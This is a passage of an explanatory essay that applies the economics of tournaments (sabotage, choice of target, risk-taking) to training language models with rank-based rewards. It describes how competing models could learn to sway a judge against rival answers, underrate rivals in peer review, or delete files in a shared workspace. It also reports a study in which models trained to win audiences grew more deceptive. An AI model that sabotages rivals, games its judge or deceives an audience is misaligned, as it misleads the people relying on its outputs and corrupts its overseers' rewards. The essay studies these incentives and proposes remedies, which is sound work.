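With only two contestants, Ada can only harm Ben. With a third, each contestant can choose whom to harm. Suppose only first place earns a prize, Ada aims for an output of 2, Ben for 1 and Cara for 0, and each one's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If Ben destroys 0.1 units of Ada's output, his chance of winning rises by about 2 percentage points. If he destroys 0.1 units of Cara's, it rises by only about 0.2 points, because he usually beats Cara anyway, and beating her doesn't win him the prize if Ada finishes ahead of him. Cara also gains more by harming Ada than by harming Ben, so both have more reason to sabotage Ada than each other.

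Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, proves that this holds for many distributions of luck, including the normal, when each rival's sabotage removes output independently of the others'. He also considers the case where damage is proportional to sabotage and the cost of sabotage depends only on the total amount a contestant does. If every contestant then both works and sabotages every rival, they sabotage the stronger ones more, so that all have the same chance of winning despite their different abilities. The tournament therefore promotes someone at random. The ablest people may also decide not to enter because they expect the most sabotage, which leaves the employer choosing among the weakest.

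Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also found that abler people face more attacks. But Münster points out that in Chen's model, the contestant with the highest expected output isn't always the main target. Each additional attack on the same person does less damage, so contestants may do better to attack someone others have left alone. Münster's result of equal chances also requires that abilities don't differ too much. Otherwise, some contestants stop attacking some of their rivals.

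The choice of target also depends on the prizes. If everyone except the last contestant receives the higher prize, contestants attack the weakest to make sure that somebody else comes last. Chowdhury and Gürtler present this prize structure as a possible remedy, because it gives able people less reason to stay away. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, similarly warn that giving the whole prize to the winner can make it hard to tell who is best.

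*ArenaRL* trains language models with evenly spaced rewards for every rank, which changes the incentives for sabotage again. Beating any rival is worth the same amount, so a competitor gains most by harming the rival closest in quality, because a little damage is most likely to change their order. In the example, Ada and Cara are equally far from Ben in quality, so he would gain equally by harming either.

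### When more rivals mean less sabotage

Ada improves her chances against everyone when she improves her own output, but only against Ben when she harms him. The other contestants also benefit from that harm, without any effort of their own. Chowdhury and Gürtler attribute this argument to a 2000 paper by Konrad. With n equal contestants, one unit of sabotage against one rival is worth 1/(n − 1) as much to Ada as one unit of effort. Sabotage is therefore worth as much as effort in a contest of two, but only a seventh as much in a contest of eight.

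Whether this reduces the total damage depends on the cost of spreading it around. Take the cost functions from the example and set R = 1:

- If the cost depends on the total harm that a worker does to all rivals, the damage each worker suffers falls from 0.25 units in a contest of two to 0.036 in a contest of eight.
- If each victim is a separate project with its own cost of 2s², Ada does 0.036 units of damage to each of seven rivals. They all do the same, so every worker still loses 0.25 units.

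Adding contestants also doesn't reduce sabotage if a single act harms everybody else at once. Harbring and Irlenbusch tested this kind of sabotage in a 2008 experiment and found that group size made no difference.

### What people do when they can harm a rival

Saboteurs hide what they do, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students spend half an hour printing letters, putting them in envelopes and addressing the envelopes by hand. Groups of eight worked in the same room, and each student then counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier later assessed all the envelopes, which gave the study an independent standard.

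Under the piece rate, each envelope earned $1 multiplied by its quality. The tournament added a $25 bonus for the person with the highest quality-adjusted output. One version counted only the experimenter's assessment, while the other averaged it with those of the seven rivals.

| Pay scheme | Envelopes | Quality-adjusted output, letter carrier | Quality-adjusted output, rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
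| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, experimenter's assessment | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, rivals' assessments included | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output when rivals had no influence on who received it, but when they did, output fell below the level under the piece rate. When students undercounted a rival's envelopes, the rival had usually produced more than they had, as the theory of targets predicts. In nine cases they recorded none. Underrating quality was more common than undercounting, perhaps because it is easier to defend.

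Most of the loss in this experiment came from students doing less work. Only 60% of the students assessed by their rivals expected an honest count, and students who expected one produced more. Once Carpenter and colleagues controlled for this expectation, rivals' assessments no longer had a clear effect on output. But they asked students about their expectations at the end of the session, after the students had inspected each other's work, so some answers may reflect what the students had just seen or done.

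About half of the underrating seems not to have been strategic. Rivals rated each other about two envelopes too low in the tournament where their ratings counted, and still about one too low in the tournament where they didn't. Under the piece rate, participants rated each other slightly too high.

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) tested the effect of the prize spread more directly. Their 336 students played in groups of four for 30 rounds. In each group, one student acted as employer and chose the prize spread, and the other three each chose how much effort to make and how much to sabotage, both of which cost them money. Each unit of sabotage reduced each rival's output by one unit. The table compares the predicted and actual effects of raising the spread by 100.

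| Change when the spread rises by 100 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 29.2 | 11.0 |
| Sabotage | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Output per worker | 12.5 | 3.0 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize spread, though less than Lazear's theory predicts. Because each person had two saboteurs, sabotage destroyed about 75% of the additional effort, compared with a predicted 57%. The students acting as employers chose the spreads, so groups with wide spreads may have differed in other ways.

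These employers also behaved as if sabotage reduced the value of a tournament. They offered unequal prizes about 85% of the time when sabotage was impossible and 59% of the time when it was possible. Their most common choice when it was impossible combined the widest prize spread with the lower wage bill.

Harbring and Irlenbusch's instructions at first called the two choices only A and B. Describing the setting as a workplace and calling the harmful choice "sabotage" lowered its average level from 9.5 to 7.1. Letting everyone exchange messages lowered it to 4.4, partly because groups then agreed on high, equal wages. But higher total wages increased effort without reducing sabotage. Working harder to thank a generous employer also improves a worker's chance of winning, whereas giving up sabotage reduces it.

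Spanish football provided a natural experiment in the 1990s, when the league began to award three points for a win instead of two. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that, according to Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, teams responded by fielding more attackers and more defenders and committing more fouls. The same teams also played in a competition whose rewards did not change, which helped to separate the effect of the new rule from other trends. The number of goals did not change overall. Fouls are a reasonable measure of sabotage, but the number of defenders is a poor one, because stopping the other team from scoring is part of the game.

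### Would workers avoid a contest that invites sabotage?

Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, studied 630 experienced vegetable packers in rural West Bengal. Workers had three minutes to pack as many of 150 tomatoes as they could without damaging them. They competed in groups of three, ranked by the number packed multiplied by a quality rating. Each group's prizes totalled 1,400 rupees. The winner received 600, 800 or 1,000 rupees, and the other two split the rest equally.

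Every worker tried two of these schemes and then chose one for a final round. For some workers, an expert judged the baskets. For others, the two rivals judged them, while the expert secretly assessed the same baskets for comparison.

| Choice of prizes (winner, others) | Chose the narrower spread, expert judging | Chose the narrower spread, rivals judging |
|---|---|---|
| 600, 400 or 800, 300 | 1% | 43% |
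| 600, 400 or 1,000, 200 | 0% | 91% |
| 800, 300 or 1,000, 200 | 0% | 77% |

The packers had reason to be wary of their rivals. When the winner's prize rose from 600 to 800 rupees, the average quality rating rivals gave fell from 77% to 66%. The expert's rating of the same baskets hardly changed, going from 87% to 86%, so worse packing does not explain the rivals' lower ratings. In 30% to 40% of groups, the rivals' ranking differed from the expert's.

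Differences between villages could explain part of the gap in the main comparison, because Dugar and Kamei tested judging by rivals in December 2023 and judging by the expert in June and November 2024, in different villages. An additional test in June 2024 provides a better comparison, because it took place in the same village as one of the tests with an expert. Rivals judged the baskets, and the workers could choose between prizes of 450 and 300 rupees and prizes of 1,250 and 250. The wider spread offered 583 rupees on average instead of 350, yet 60% chose the narrower one. When the expert judged, all 90 workers in that village had chosen the wider spread, although in that test it offered no more money on average than the narrower one.

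This supports Dugar and Kamei's conclusion that workers avoided sabotage, not inequality itself. The size of the effect is less certain. Across the three tests with an expert, 269 of 270 workers chose the wider spread, although the standard model predicted they would prefer the narrower one because it required less effort for the same average pay. Dugar and Kamei suggest that people also enjoy winning, but a result this lopsided needs replication.

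### Can one answer harm another?

A policy that writes several answers to a prompt normally samples each one separately, without access to the others, so nothing in one answer can make another worse. In the example's terms, s has no effect on the rival's output, so training doesn't favor increasing it. Ada and Ben are in a similar position when they work in separate buildings and an outsider counts their output.

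Sabotage can still happen indirectly, through the judge. If the judge reads two answers together, a sentence in one can change the judge's assessment of the other. For example, an answer might warn that any reply that gives a single figure oversimplifies. The model can write this without seeing the rival answer, because it can learn what rival answers usually contain.

Suppose two answers each deserve a score of 5.0. Adding a warning to one makes it 0.1 points worse but lowers the judge's opinion of the other by 0.4 points.

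| Answers compared | Score of the first | Score of the second | Effect on the first answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the warning | 5.0 | 5.0 | – |
| Only the first has it | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.3 |
| Both have it | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but they follow the same logic as the two-worker example. Training would reinforce the warning until every answer contained it. The policy would still win half of its comparisons with itself, but all its answers would be worse. If the judge scored each answer alone, the warning would lower the answer's score by 0.1 points and bring no benefit, so training would discourage it. The warning works by lowering a rival's score, unlike added length or confidence that exploits a judge's bias.

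More direct routes open when models do more than write separate answers.

| Arrangement | What one contestant can do to another | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, each scored alone by an outside judge | Nothing | Workers in separate buildings with an outside inspector |
| Separate answers, judged side by side | Change how the judge reads the rival | Negative advertising |
| One answer written after reading the other | Criticize it, fairly or unfairly | Candidates in a debate |
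| Competing models that review each other | Underrate the rival | Students who count each other's envelopes |
| Several models that share files or tools | Delete, block, mislead or withhold help | Colleagues in the same office |

When criticism of a rival's answer points out a real mistake, the rival loses but the judge learns something. Chowdhury and Gürtler make a similar point about politics, where exposing an opponent's lie fits the definition of sabotage but helps voters. If the judge can't check the criticism, however, training may reward false criticism as much as true criticism.

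A model that reviews its rivals has an incentive to underrate them only if its own reward depends on the resulting ranking and training updates its reviews as well as its answers. Developers can avoid this by using a separate, frozen judge, which receives no reward based on the ranking. If copies of one policy compete and grade each other, harsh grading could spread even though no copy benefits once all of them do it. In the extreme case, every copy gives every rival the lowest mark, all the answers tie, and the rewards no longer reflect quality.

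Subtracting the group's average is harmless only if each agent's score depends on its own actions alone, so agents that share a workspace need particular care. Suppose eight agents share files, and one deletes a file, which lowers a rival's score by 1 point. The group's average falls by 0.125, so the saboteur's advantage rises by 0.125 before any division by the standard deviation. Raising its own score by a point would increase its advantage by 0.875, and so would lowering all seven rivals' scores by a point each. An agent could therefore benefit from harming the others even if each agent's score is absolute.

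The training experiments described in earlier sections can't show whether models learn to sabotage their rivals, because the models in *ArenaRL*, *Tournament-GRPO* and *Elo-Evolve* wrote their answers separately and a judge with nothing at stake compared them. At most, an answer could have influenced how the judge read its rival. A direct test could copy Carpenter and colleagues' design. Developers would train one group of models whose reviews of each other affect their rewards and another whose reviews do not, then compare both groups' reviews with an outside judge's. If the first group became harsher only toward its rivals, and especially toward the better ones, that would be evidence of sabotage.

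### Winning an audience by deceiving it

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to a test of competitive training, but it measured a different kind of misconduct. El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. The models became more successful and less honest:

- In sales, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing.
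- In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behavior.

This happened even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

A seller who falsely claims a feature for their own product raises their measured performance without changing the rival's product. In economists' terms, this is closer to cheating than to sabotage. A false claim about an opposing candidate would count as sabotage, but a total for disinformation doesn't separate sabotage from cheating.

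The distinction between deception and sabotage affects the choice of remedy. Deception benefits the sender whenever the audience can't check what it reads, whether it compares two messages or scores one at a time. A seller paid for each sale instead of for winning would have the same reason to exaggerate. Sabotage benefits the saboteur only if the reward depends on how a rival does, so removing that dependence can remove the motive.

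### Which remedies carry over to training?

An employer can reduce sabotage by making the prizes more equal, but this also reduces effort. The equivalent in training is to make rewards smaller relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which weakens the reinforcement of both harmful tactics and good answers. GRPO divides scores by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking the scores has no effect, and developers have to increase the penalty or skip the division.

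Lazear suggested keeping competitors in different places to make it harder for them to harm each other. This is disruptive in an office where people need to cooperate, but easy when a policy only has to write several independent answers. For agents, developers can give each contestant its own copy of the files and tools. Separation removes the opportunity for direct harm without weakening the reward for good work, so developers should try it first wherever the task allows. It can't help with tasks whose purpose is to have agents work together.

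Developers can also keep contestants from learning who is ahead. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment with three-person contests in which contestants sabotaged whoever was leading before the final round. Knowing this, contestants worked less at the start to avoid becoming the target, but they worked harder when the organizer kept the interim results secret.

The tomato packers accepted wide prize spreads almost unanimously when the judge was an expert with nothing to gain. For language models, this means a contestant's reviews shouldn't affect its own ranking. An answer that disparages its rival can still sway an outside judge, so developers could score a sample of answers individually and look for any that do well only in direct comparison.

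Penalties deter sabotage only if someone detects it. Judo officials penalize certain defensive moves that hinder an opponent's attack. When a 2009 rule change let each fighter commit one such offense without a penalty, the number of offenses rose, according to a study by Balafoutas and colleagues that Chowdhury and Gürtler review. Developers can detect some sabotage more easily than most employers can, because they can log every action in a shared workspace. They can easily find a deleted file this way, but not withheld information.

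**Absolute standards.** A piece rate or a fixed standard removes the reward for harming a rival, but it also lets a generous judge or an easy prompt affect the reward, which comparison would correct for. For agents that share a workspace, developers can keep much of the benefit of comparison by subtracting the average score of separate agents that attempted the same task elsewhere. This still corrects for an easy prompt, and an agent can't raise its advantage by harming agents it can't reach.

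Developers can go further and reward all the agents for their combined result. In the example with the deleted file, the saboteur would then lose a full point instead of gaining an eighth. It would also gain as much by raising a rival's score as by raising its own. But an agent that contributes nothing receives the same reward as the rest, so it takes more training samples to determine whose actions helped.

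## Do comparisons reward gambling?

A contestant who is losing can also try to win by taking a bigger risk, without working harder or harming a rival. The workers in Lazear and Rosen's model cannot do this, but a fund manager can by buying riskier shares. A language model can likewise write an answer that is sure to be acceptable, or one that may be either excellent or wrong.

### Who gains from a wider spread of results?

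Suppose Ada's and Ben's outputs are independent and normally distributed, with averages μ_Ada and μ_Ben and standard deviations σ_Ada and σ_Ben. Ada's lead is then also normal, with an average of μ_Ada − μ_Ben and a variance of σ_Ada² + σ_Ben². She wins if her lead is above zero, which has probability

Φ([μ_Ada − μ_Ben] / √(σ_Ada² + σ_Ben²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If Ada takes more risk, σ_Ada rises, the fraction moves toward zero, and her chance of winning moves toward one half. This helps her if she is behind on average and hurts her if she is ahead. If the averages are equal, her chance is one half however much risk she takes.

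In the table, Ben's standard deviation is 1.

| Ada's standard deviation | Chance of winning when 1 unit behind | Chance of winning when 1 unit ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 1 | 24% | 76% |
| 3 | 38% | 62% |
| 10 | 46% | 54% |

When Ada is behind, increasing her standard deviation from 1 to 3 raises her chance of winning from 0.24 to 0.38, although she produces no more on average. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, prove that in the last stage of a two-player contest with a limit on risk, the leader takes no risk and the trailing player takes as much as possible. This holds for any symmetric distribution with a single peak.

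A leader with several rivals has to beat the luckiest of them, so playing safe works only if the lead is big enough. Suppose the rivals all have the same expected performance, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the leader can choose a standard deviation of 0 (safe) or 1 (risky).

| Leader's margin | One rival: safe, risky | Two rivals: safe, risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58%, 56% | 34%, 39% |
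| 1 | 84%, 76% | 71%, 63% |

A leader who is ahead by 0.2 should play safe against one rival but gamble against two. Chen and colleagues also find that with three or more players, everyone gambles in the first stage, because whoever comes out ahead can then protect a large lead.

Gambling can make a contest worse at finding the best person. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) shows that adding contestants can lower the chance that an able one wins. For example, suppose half of all candidates are able, and an able candidate always beats a less able one when both play safe. Any candidate can instead gamble, which succeeds 30% of the time for able candidates and 20% for the others. A candidate whose gamble succeeds beats everyone who played safe, and one whose gamble fails finishes below them.

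- With two candidates, neither type gains by gambling. An able candidate wins unless both are less able, so the chance is 75%.
- With a very large number of candidates, somebody's gamble always succeeds, so playing safe never wins. Everyone gambles, and the winner is able only 60% of the time.

### Risk as a way to avoid work

In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let workers in Lazear and Rosen's tournament choose both their effort and the spread of their results. He found that in the only equilibrium, workers take too much risk and make little effort.

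In the earlier example with prizes of 2.77 and −0.77, luck has a standard deviation of 1, both workers aim for 1, and each expects a payoff of 0.50. Suppose Ada can raise her standard deviation to 3 at no cost. If she keeps aiming for 1, she still wins half the time. But her effort now affects the result less, so she does best to aim for only 0.44. Her chance of winning falls to 43%, but her cost of effort falls from 0.50 to 0.10, so her expected payoff rises to 0.65.

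The temptation to gamble is even stronger if workers see each other's choice of method before they decide how hard to work. If either takes more risk, both then work less, and each still wins half the time.

| Standard deviations of Ada and Ben | Effort of each | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

Each worker gains by adding risk, whatever the other does. The outcome resembles collusion because both work less for the same prizes, but it requires no agreement. In the last row, the employer pays 2 for an expected output of 0.67.

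Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the worker with the "most moderate" output, for example by rewarding whoever comes closer to a target. If both workers aim at the target and Ada raises her standard deviation from 1 to 3, her chance of being closer falls from 50% to 20%. The employer should set the target above the output he wants, because a worker aiming exactly at the target can save some effort by aiming slightly lower, while barely reducing her chance of winning.

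An obvious weakness of such a scheme is that a worker who overshoots gains by wasting output. Hvide and Kristiansen give the example of fund managers, who would have a reason to inflate their trading costs. Hvide nevertheless thought the result might help explain workplace norms that promote mediocrity.

Large prizes can work well even when contestants are free to gamble. *Choosing your own luck* analyzes another model in which contestants choose their own risk, and proves that giving the whole prize to the winner maximizes expected effort for almost any cost of effort. Whether large prizes are a mistake therefore depends on both whether and how contestants can change their risk.

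### A prize for the best or a penalty for the worst

A tournament can give a prize to the best contestant or a penalty to the worst. Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that in large contests the penalty motivates effort better. With 100 workers and one prize, a worker who gives up loses only a 1% chance of winning. With one penalty instead, giving up raises the worker's chance of receiving it from 1% to almost 100%. The penalty can therefore deter shirking even though a worker who makes the intended effort rarely receives it.

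*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) shows that the better choice also depends on the distribution of luck. In its model, an employer divides a fixed budget among risk-neutral workers and cannot charge anyone for losing, and luck affects results enough that nobody gives up. If extreme luck is rare, as in a normal distribution, the whole budget should go to the winner. If luck follows a power law, in which enormous successes are fairly common, everyone except the worker who finishes last should receive the same prize. This is because effort matters most where workers finish close together, and under a power law they are usually far apart at the top and close together near the bottom.

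These results concern effort. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) analyzes risk-taking by contestants whose average result is fixed but who can choose any distribution of results at or above zero. In equilibrium, the expected prize must rise in proportion to the result. If it rose faster over some range, contestants would make results in that range more likely until the advantage disappeared.

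Suppose eight contestants each have an average result of 1, and only the best receives a prize. A result at quantile p beats a share p of results, so it beats all seven others with probability p⁷. The result must be proportional to this probability, and because the average is 1, it equals 8p⁷. The table applies the same reasoning to other prizes.

| Who receives a prize | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Best possible |
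|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best | 0.00 | 0.06 | 3.83 | 8.00 |
| Everyone, in evenly spaced amounts | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Everyone except the worst, equally | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

A single prize for the best produces mostly poor results and a few superb ones. A penalty for the worst produces the narrowest spread, with most results slightly above average, but it also produces rare failures, with about one result in 100 below 0.08. Because the average is fixed, a contestant who usually does slightly better than average must occasionally do much worse.

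Fang and colleagues tested the model by having people draw their preferred distributions on a screen. The choices mostly moved in the predicted directions. Concentrating prizes at the top led people to choose distributions with more spread and a longer tail of high results.

Gambling can also be useful. Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out that a contest may lead cautious workers to adopt riskier methods that are more productive on average. Fang and colleagues note that when only the best result matters, as when a company will develop one of several designs, risk raises the expected quality of the design it chooses.

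An employer who wants less gambling can require a clear margin of victory. Nalebuff and Stiglitz recommend such a margin because it reduces the risk that workers bear for a given incentive. It also gives risk-averse workers a reason to avoid gambling. Suppose Ada and Ben are equally good, their output has a standard deviation of 1, and a win requires a lead of 1. Each wins 24% of the time, and the rest are ties. If Ada raises her standard deviation to 3, her chances of a clear win and a clear loss both rise to 38%. If she is risk-averse, she would prefer a tie to an equal chance of winning or losing. In an ordinary tournament, she has no such reason for caution, because her chance of winning is 50% whatever her standard deviation.

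### Do losing fund managers gamble?

Mutual funds provide a natural test because investors put new money into the year's best performers but withdraw little from the worst. strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry* describes a typical bonus of 100% of salary for managers in the top quarter, 50% for those in the next quarter, and nothing for those below the median. A manager who is below the median in the summer therefore has little to lose by taking more risk.

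Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth funds and treated each calendar year as a separate contest. They divided the funds into winners and losers at midyear, then compared the volatility of each fund's returns before and after. The losers increased their volatility more than the winners did, and the effect grew stronger in later years as investors paid more attention to rankings.

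Later studies disagreed about whether this was gambling:

- Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the effect disappeared when he measured volatility from daily instead of monthly returns. Daily returns are correlated with each other, which biases the monthly estimates.
- Jans and Otten (2005), in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, examined 422 British funds. From 1989 to 1996, losers raised their risk more than winners for four of the five midyear dates they tried. From 1997 to 2003, winners raised theirs more, again for four of the five.
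- Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, traced the mixed results to a bias in the method. Sorting funds by their returns also sorts them by their risk. In a rising market, for example, many winners may be funds that took unusually high risk, and their risk then tends to fall back toward normal even if no manager reacts to the ranking. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that losing managers raised their risk.

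Jans and Otten suggested that winning managers had read the 1996 study and begun to anticipate the losers' gambles. The bias Schwarz identified may explain the reversal more simply, since the later period included several years of falling share prices.

Chen and colleagues found in daily data from 1999 to 2022 that leading funds reduced their annualized volatility by 0.421% relative to funds in the middle. Trailing funds also reduced theirs, by 0.337%, which the two-player rule does not predict. They suggest that managers of trailing funds feared dismissal, which would act as a penalty for the worst performers. Funds with larger leads cut their risk more, as the theory of tournaments with several rivals predicts. The evidence that leaders protect a large lead is therefore more consistent than the evidence that losers gamble.

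### Weightlifters and students

Weightlifting gives a more direct measure of risk because athletes announce each weight before they try to lift it. They have three attempts at each of two types of lift, and the best successful lift of each type counts. Choosing a heavier weight brings a better score if the lift succeeds, but it also raises the chance that the attempt adds nothing.

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, followed 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the weights each athlete announced at different ranks within the same competition, so differences in ability between athletes can't explain the results. Announced weights rose steadily from first place to sixth, then fell. Below seventeenth place, they were not clearly different from the leader's.

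An athlete in sixth place announced about 1.8 kilograms more than the same athlete would have in first, roughly half the usual increase between attempts. With a simpler statistical method, the estimated difference was 0.9 kilograms, and the largest differences between neighboring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, where medals are at stake. The decline below sixth place also makes sense, since an athlete far behind is unlikely to win a medal even if a gamble succeeds.

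Athletes were also at least 10% more likely to complete a lift of a given weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this to pressure. The difference in success would not affect their measure of risk, which uses only the announced weights.

People may also gamble when they have no reason to. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave each of 192 students 100 units of play money, which they could bet in a lottery with a one-in-five chance of success. Whoever had the most at the end of the round won a cash prize. With four or fewer players, the best strategy is to bet nothing, because the others will probably lose their bets. But the average bet was 17.8 units with two players and 36.7 with four. It rose to about 50 when the students learned how much each round's winner had.

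The winner's total shows students the gamble that succeeded but not those that failed. Training that samples several answers and scores all of them counts the failures too. If three of four players bet nothing and one gambles, the gambler wins 20% of the time, less than the 25% average, so training on these results would discourage the gamble. A language model's attitude to risk should therefore depend mainly on the rewards it receives for success and failure.

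### How the reward rule changes the value of a gamble

A language model gambles when it answers in a way that sometimes turns out well and sometimes badly, such as naming an exact date when it is unsure. Whether training reinforces gambling depends on the rank-to-reward rule, which sets an answer's reward based on its rank within its group.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a prompt. A safe answer always falls at quantile 0.6 of the policy's answers. A risky answer falls at quantile 0.95 half the time and 0.15 the other half, for an average of 0.55. The table applies to a judge that always ranks answers correctly.

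| Reward rule | Safe answer | Gamble | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced from 1 down to 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 for each of the best four | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Knockout, 1 point per win | 0.84 | 1.33 | 0.88 |
| 1 for the best only | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| −1 for the worst only | −0.002 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

With evenly spaced rewards, which *ArenaRL* uses, an answer's expected reward equals its average quantile, so the safe answer does better. If only the best answer earns a reward, an answer at quantile q earns it with probability q⁷:

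- The safe answer earns 0.6⁷, or about 0.03.
- The gamble earns half of 0.95⁷ plus half of 0.15⁷, or about 0.35.

Penalizing only the worst answer reverses the preference and favors the safe answer, because the safe answer comes last in about one group in 600 and the gamble in about one in six.

The last column matters because training reinforces an answer only if it gets a higher reward than average. Under the rule that rewards only the best answer, the safe answer gets a below-average reward, so training makes it rarer even though it is better than 60% of the policy's answers.

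The knockout row describes the simplest design in *Tournament-GRPO*, where each winner earns a point and advances. An answer at quantile q wins at least one match with probability q, at least two with probability q³, and all three with probability q⁷. Each further point is harder to earn, which favors a model whose answers are sometimes excellent. Repeating the knockout with new draws makes the reward less noisy but doesn't remove this effect. *ArenaRL* also runs a knockout, but it spaces its rewards evenly, which removes the effect.

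When a group has two answers, the better one receives +1 and the worse one −1, so the reward depends only on the average win rate. A policy compared with itself is evenly matched, so it has no general reason to gamble. Gambling raises the win rate against a stronger fixed opponent and lowers it once the policy has overtaken that opponent. In *Elo-Evolve*, one opponent started 650 rating points above the policy, a gap at which gambling could help.

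### When a disaster costs no more than a narrow loss

Nalebuff and Stiglitz observed that when only rank counts, "a mile is as good as a miss." They were describing workers who stop trying, but the same applies to answers, since one that fails badly is penalized no more than one that narrowly loses.

Suppose a policy can write cautious or bold answers, and 5% of the bold ones contain a failure. Judges prefer a bold answer without a failure to a cautious one 60% of the time. In one case, the failure is a harmless slip, which loses to the cautious answer 99% of the time. In the other, the failure is dangerous advice, which loses to the harmless slip 99% of the time and to the cautious answer almost always.

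A win-rate reward hardly distinguishes the two cases. A reward model can distinguish them if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the judgments include comparisons between bad answers. A 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, so the slip scores 4.6 below the cautious answer and the dangerous advice 9.2 below it. A successful bold answer scores 0.4 above the cautious answer.

| Failure in 5% of bold answers | Bold answer's win rate against the cautious one | Bold answer's average score minus the cautious one's |
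|---|---|---|
| Harmless slip | 57.1% | +0.16 |
| Dangerous advice | 57.0% | −0.07 |

Training on wins favors boldness in both cases, while training on the reward model's scores favors it only when the failure is harmless.

This protection is fragile. If developers compare failures only with good answers, mild and severe failures both lose nearly every time, and it takes a few hundred judgments to distinguish a 99% loss rate from a 99.99% loss rate. The score also may not reflect how harmful an answer is, because judges might reject a rude answer as reliably as one that recommends a fatal dose.

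Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also discard much of the margin. In groups of eight, the lowest possible advantage is −2.65, however bad the answer. To prevent rare disasters, developers therefore need a separate penalty that this division doesn't shrink, or a filter that blocks disastrous answers before users see them.

### Training for the best of several answers

Sometimes developers want a model to gamble. If a program can test every answer, the model can make many attempts, and only the best one matters. Pass-at-k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each is correct independently with probability p, it equals

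1 − (1 − p)^k

The slope of this formula, k(1 − p)^(k−1), measures how much a small improvement in p raises pass-at-k. For k = 8, the slope is 3.8 when p is 0.1 and only 0.01 when p is 0.6. Training on pass-at-k therefore concentrates on prompts that the model rarely solves, whereas training on single answers gives equal weight to an improvement at every p.

It also rewards variety. Suppose only one of two methods solves each problem, and the model cannot tell which. The first works for 60% of problems and the second for the other 40%.

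| How often the policy uses the first method | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | 60% |
| 60% of the time | 52% | 99% |

Training on single answers leads to the first row, and training on pass-at-8 favors a mixture like the second row. Under pass-at-8, an answer adds to the group's result only when it is right and the other seven are wrong, so an unusual approach can be valuable even if it usually fails.

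In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) derived a way to train directly on this objective by transforming the rewards of a group of answers. They found that a larger k helped models solve harder problems. Lowering k during training improved single answers as well, which suggests that methods found through early gambles can later become reliable.

The benefit depends on recognizing the best answer. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling*, trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, for this kind of use. The share of competition mathematics problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose from 60% to 67%. When the system had to pick one of the 32 answers, its accuracy rose only from 26.8% to 30.8%, so most of the variety did not help someone who needed a single answer.

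Ordinary training often has the opposite effect and makes answers more alike. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. *ProRL* (2025) later found that much longer training could expand the range of problems a model solved even with many attempts, so the loss is not inevitable.

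Those models received rewards for correct answers, not for beating other answers, so ranking did not cause the narrowing. Ranking can also narrow a policy, since a policy that always writes the best answer is stable under win-rate rewards. But a narrow policy can still be risky, because a model can repeat the same bold guess in every answer, so that all the answers succeed or fail together. The guess is then a common shock, and comparing those answers with each other neither rewards nor penalizes it.

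### Does ranking make models guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests reward models for guessing rather than admitting they don't know, because a correct answer gets 1 point and anything else gets 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, compared with 0 for admitting ignorance.

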